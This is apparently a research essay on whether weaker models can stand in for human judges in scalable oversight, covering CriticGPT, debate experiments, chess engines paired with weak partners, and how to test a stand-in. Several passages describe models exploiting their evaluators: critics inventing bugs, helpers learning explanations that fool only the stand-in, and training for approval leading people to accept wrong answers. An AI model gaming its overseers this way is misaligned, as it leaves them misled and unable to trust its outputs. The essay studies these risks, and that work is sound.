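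In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did not find more bugs than it found alone, according to Jain and colleagues. It also invented bugs, and critics that report more real bugs tend to report more imaginary ones too. Teams of people and critics invented fewer bugs than the critic alone, so the people helped by filtering its claims.

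A bug that the critic made up could affect a stand-in and a person differently. A model can check ten reported bugs one after another, but a tired reviewer may accept the first few or stop reading. If the reward depends only on the stand-in, training does little to keep the critic's list short.

Debate gives a more direct comparison. In 2024 experiments by Khan, Hughes and colleagues, judges answered questions about a story they couldn't see. Model judges' accuracy rose from 48% without help to 76% after a debate, and human judges' accuracy rose from 60% to 88%. Both gained 28 points, so in this case the effect on a model would have predicted the average effect on people well.

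Help that works on people doesn't always work on a weaker model. In the 2026 study by Carro, Mester and colleagues, debate helped human judges and GPT-5.2 but may have made Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate. A researcher who used Sonnet 4 as the stand-in might have abandoned a protocol that helps people. In this case the weaker judge's results matched people's less closely, so being weak isn't enough to make a model a good substitute.

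Studies with people also disagree. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael and colleagues, found that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy. A year earlier, Parrish and colleagues had found that arguments written by people on both sides did not help judges who were short of time. Jain and colleagues showed raters opposing outputs, which didn't help either. These outputs were twice as long as the next longest kind of help, so raters may have skipped them, and the model had not been trained to argue both sides. Time limits and length seem to matter a great deal for people, and a stand-in that reads everything would not show this.

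### Chess engines for weaker partners

Researchers can also study this question in chess, using weak engines built to imitate people. The Maia engines learned from tens of millions of games on an online chess site to predict the move a human player of a given rating would make. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) used them as weak partners for much stronger engines. The weakest Maia imitates players rated about 1100, who are better than roughly 20% of players on the site.

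In one of their games, each side has a strong engine and a weak one. Before every move, a coin flip determines which engine plays, and the two can't communicate. The strong engine therefore has to avoid positions that only it can play well. In another game, called hand and brain, the strong engine chooses the type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak engine chooses the move.

The researchers compared three new engines with Leela, an open-source engine based on DeepMind's AlphaZero:

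- The *tree* engine searches ahead using only Maia's predictions and evaluations.
- The *expector* considers who might play the next two moves and chooses the move with the best average result.
- The *attuned* engine is a version of Leela that trained further by playing these games with Maia as its partner.

All three beat Leela in both games when each side had the same Maia as its weak partner. The expector did best in the coin-flip game, scoring 66.5% with draws counted as half a win. But in ordinary chess against Leela, without partners, the expector scored only 14% and the tree engine 0.5%, so being a good partner is a different skill from playing well alone.

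In the coin-flip game, the expector's advantage came from the difference between the two weak partners. Its partner's moves lost an average of 3.37 percentage points of winning chances, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner, a difference of 0.84 points per move. This outweighed the expector's own play, which was worse than Leela's by 0.21 points per move (an average loss of 1.37 points, compared with 1.16).

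Only part of that gain comes from helping the weak partner. The new engines also raise the score by setting traps for the weak player on the other side. The attuned engine beat Leela despite showing no immediate helping effect. The final score alone therefore overstates how much these engines help.

### When the weak partner changes

Hamade and colleagues then paired the strong engines with partners they weren't designed for. Engines designed for a Maia that imitates 1900-rated players also worked well with the 1100 version, but the reverse didn't always hold. The researchers suspect that the engines designed for weaker players took risks to set traps that better players didn't fall for. If the same happens with language models, training a helper on a slightly stronger stand-in may be safer.

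They also tested an expector with 23 models, each imitating one player rated between 1400 and 1900. The expector was given only the general Maia closest to that player's rating. It still did significantly better than Leela with 18 of the 23, although its median score was only 53.3%. So a stand-in based on typical players can be useful for individuals, but much of the advantage may be lost.

The researchers limited Stockfish, a conventional chess program, until it played about as well as the 1100-rated Maia, but the two made different mistakes. Engines designed for either partner lost when paired with the other, which is the most important result for choosing a stand-in.

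A small language model could be like either of them. It learned to predict human writing, much as Maia learned to predict human moves. But fine-tuning it on correctness labels trains it to be right, not to make the mistakes a person would make. The fine-tuning that Ansh recommends lets the stand-in practice the task, but it could also make the stand-in's errors less like a person's.

The experiments used Maia in place of human players, and Hamade and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

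### Teaching grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), another chess study, did involve people. It investigated whether even the best players could learn new ideas from AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess without human games. The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activations for directions that represent concepts, then collected positions in which each concept affects the choice of move.

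Many such concepts might be impossible to teach, so the researchers used a weaker model to select the teachable ones. This student was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that hadn't yet learned the concept being tested. They trained the student on example positions and kept the concept only if the student could then use it in new positions.

Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on the selected concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in similar positions, and attempted new ones. All four improved, so concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn also helped some of the best human players in the world.

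The study doesn't show how much the student contributed to this success. It had only four participants, and a before-and-after comparison doesn't separate learning a concept from getting used to an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. To test the selection, the experimenter would also have to teach grandmasters some concepts that the student had failed to learn. If the grandmasters learned those equally well, the student would have been a poor guide to what they can learn. Schut and colleagues caution that teaching an AI may differ from teaching a person.

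The student in this study only selected material. AlphaZero received no reward for teaching it and had no chance to learn its quirks. Using a weak model as a filter is safer than using it as a source of reward, because filtering puts much less pressure on the strong model to find the weak model's mistakes. But filtering can't teach the strong model to explain anything better.

### How to test a stand-in

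A test of a stand-in should give people and the model the same questions, with and without the same help. For each question, half of the people should get the help and half should not. The experimenter can then calculate uplift for the people and the model. Comparing only the averages would miss the most important problem, as in this invented example.

| Style of help | Stand-in's uplift | People's uplift |
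|---|---|---|
| Confident verdict | 20 points | 3 points |
| Full working | 15 points | 14 points |
| Quotations | 7 points | 10 points |
| Average | 14 points | 9 points |

Training will favour the confident verdict, the style that helps people least. The averages still look encouraging because every style helps both the weaker model and people. The test therefore has to include several styles and check whether the ones that help the weaker model most also help people most.

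Accuracy alone isn't enough to match a stand-in to people, as the weakened Stockfish showed. A standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, can show whether they also make the same mistakes:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a stand-in each judge 80% of solutions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of solutions and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree 68% of the time. If they actually agree 84% of the time, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The natural comparison is the κ between two people. If that is 0.55, the stand-in's mistakes overlap with a person's nearly as much as another person's would, but if it is 0.9, they overlap much less.

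The experimenter should calculate this separately for right and wrong solutions, and include wrong ones written to deceive, because a stand-in that agrees with people on honest mistakes may still be fooled by different tricks than people are. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, practice changed which help was useful, so the people should include some who have practised the task.

A stand-in that agrees well with people before training can stop agreeing with them during it. For example, only 1% of a helper's explanations might at first be easy for the stand-in and confusing for people, but training can make them common if they earn slightly more reward. Wen and colleagues found a similar change when they trained models to win human approval and evaluators began to accept more wrong answers. Researchers therefore need to repeat the human test with outputs from late in training. Kirchner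 and colleagues repeated it after each round, which is one of the main strengths of their study. If people's accuracy starts to fall while the stand-in's keeps rising, the helper's explanations have begun to suit only the stand-in.

Such checks take relatively little human time. A study needs about 1,100 judgements in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in people's accuracy from 75% to 80%, at the usual 5% significance level. At 45 seconds per judgement, comparing two conditions takes about 27.5 hours. The total should be higher in practice, because judgements by the same person aren't independent, but still far below the 16,700 hours that people might need to grade a whole training run.
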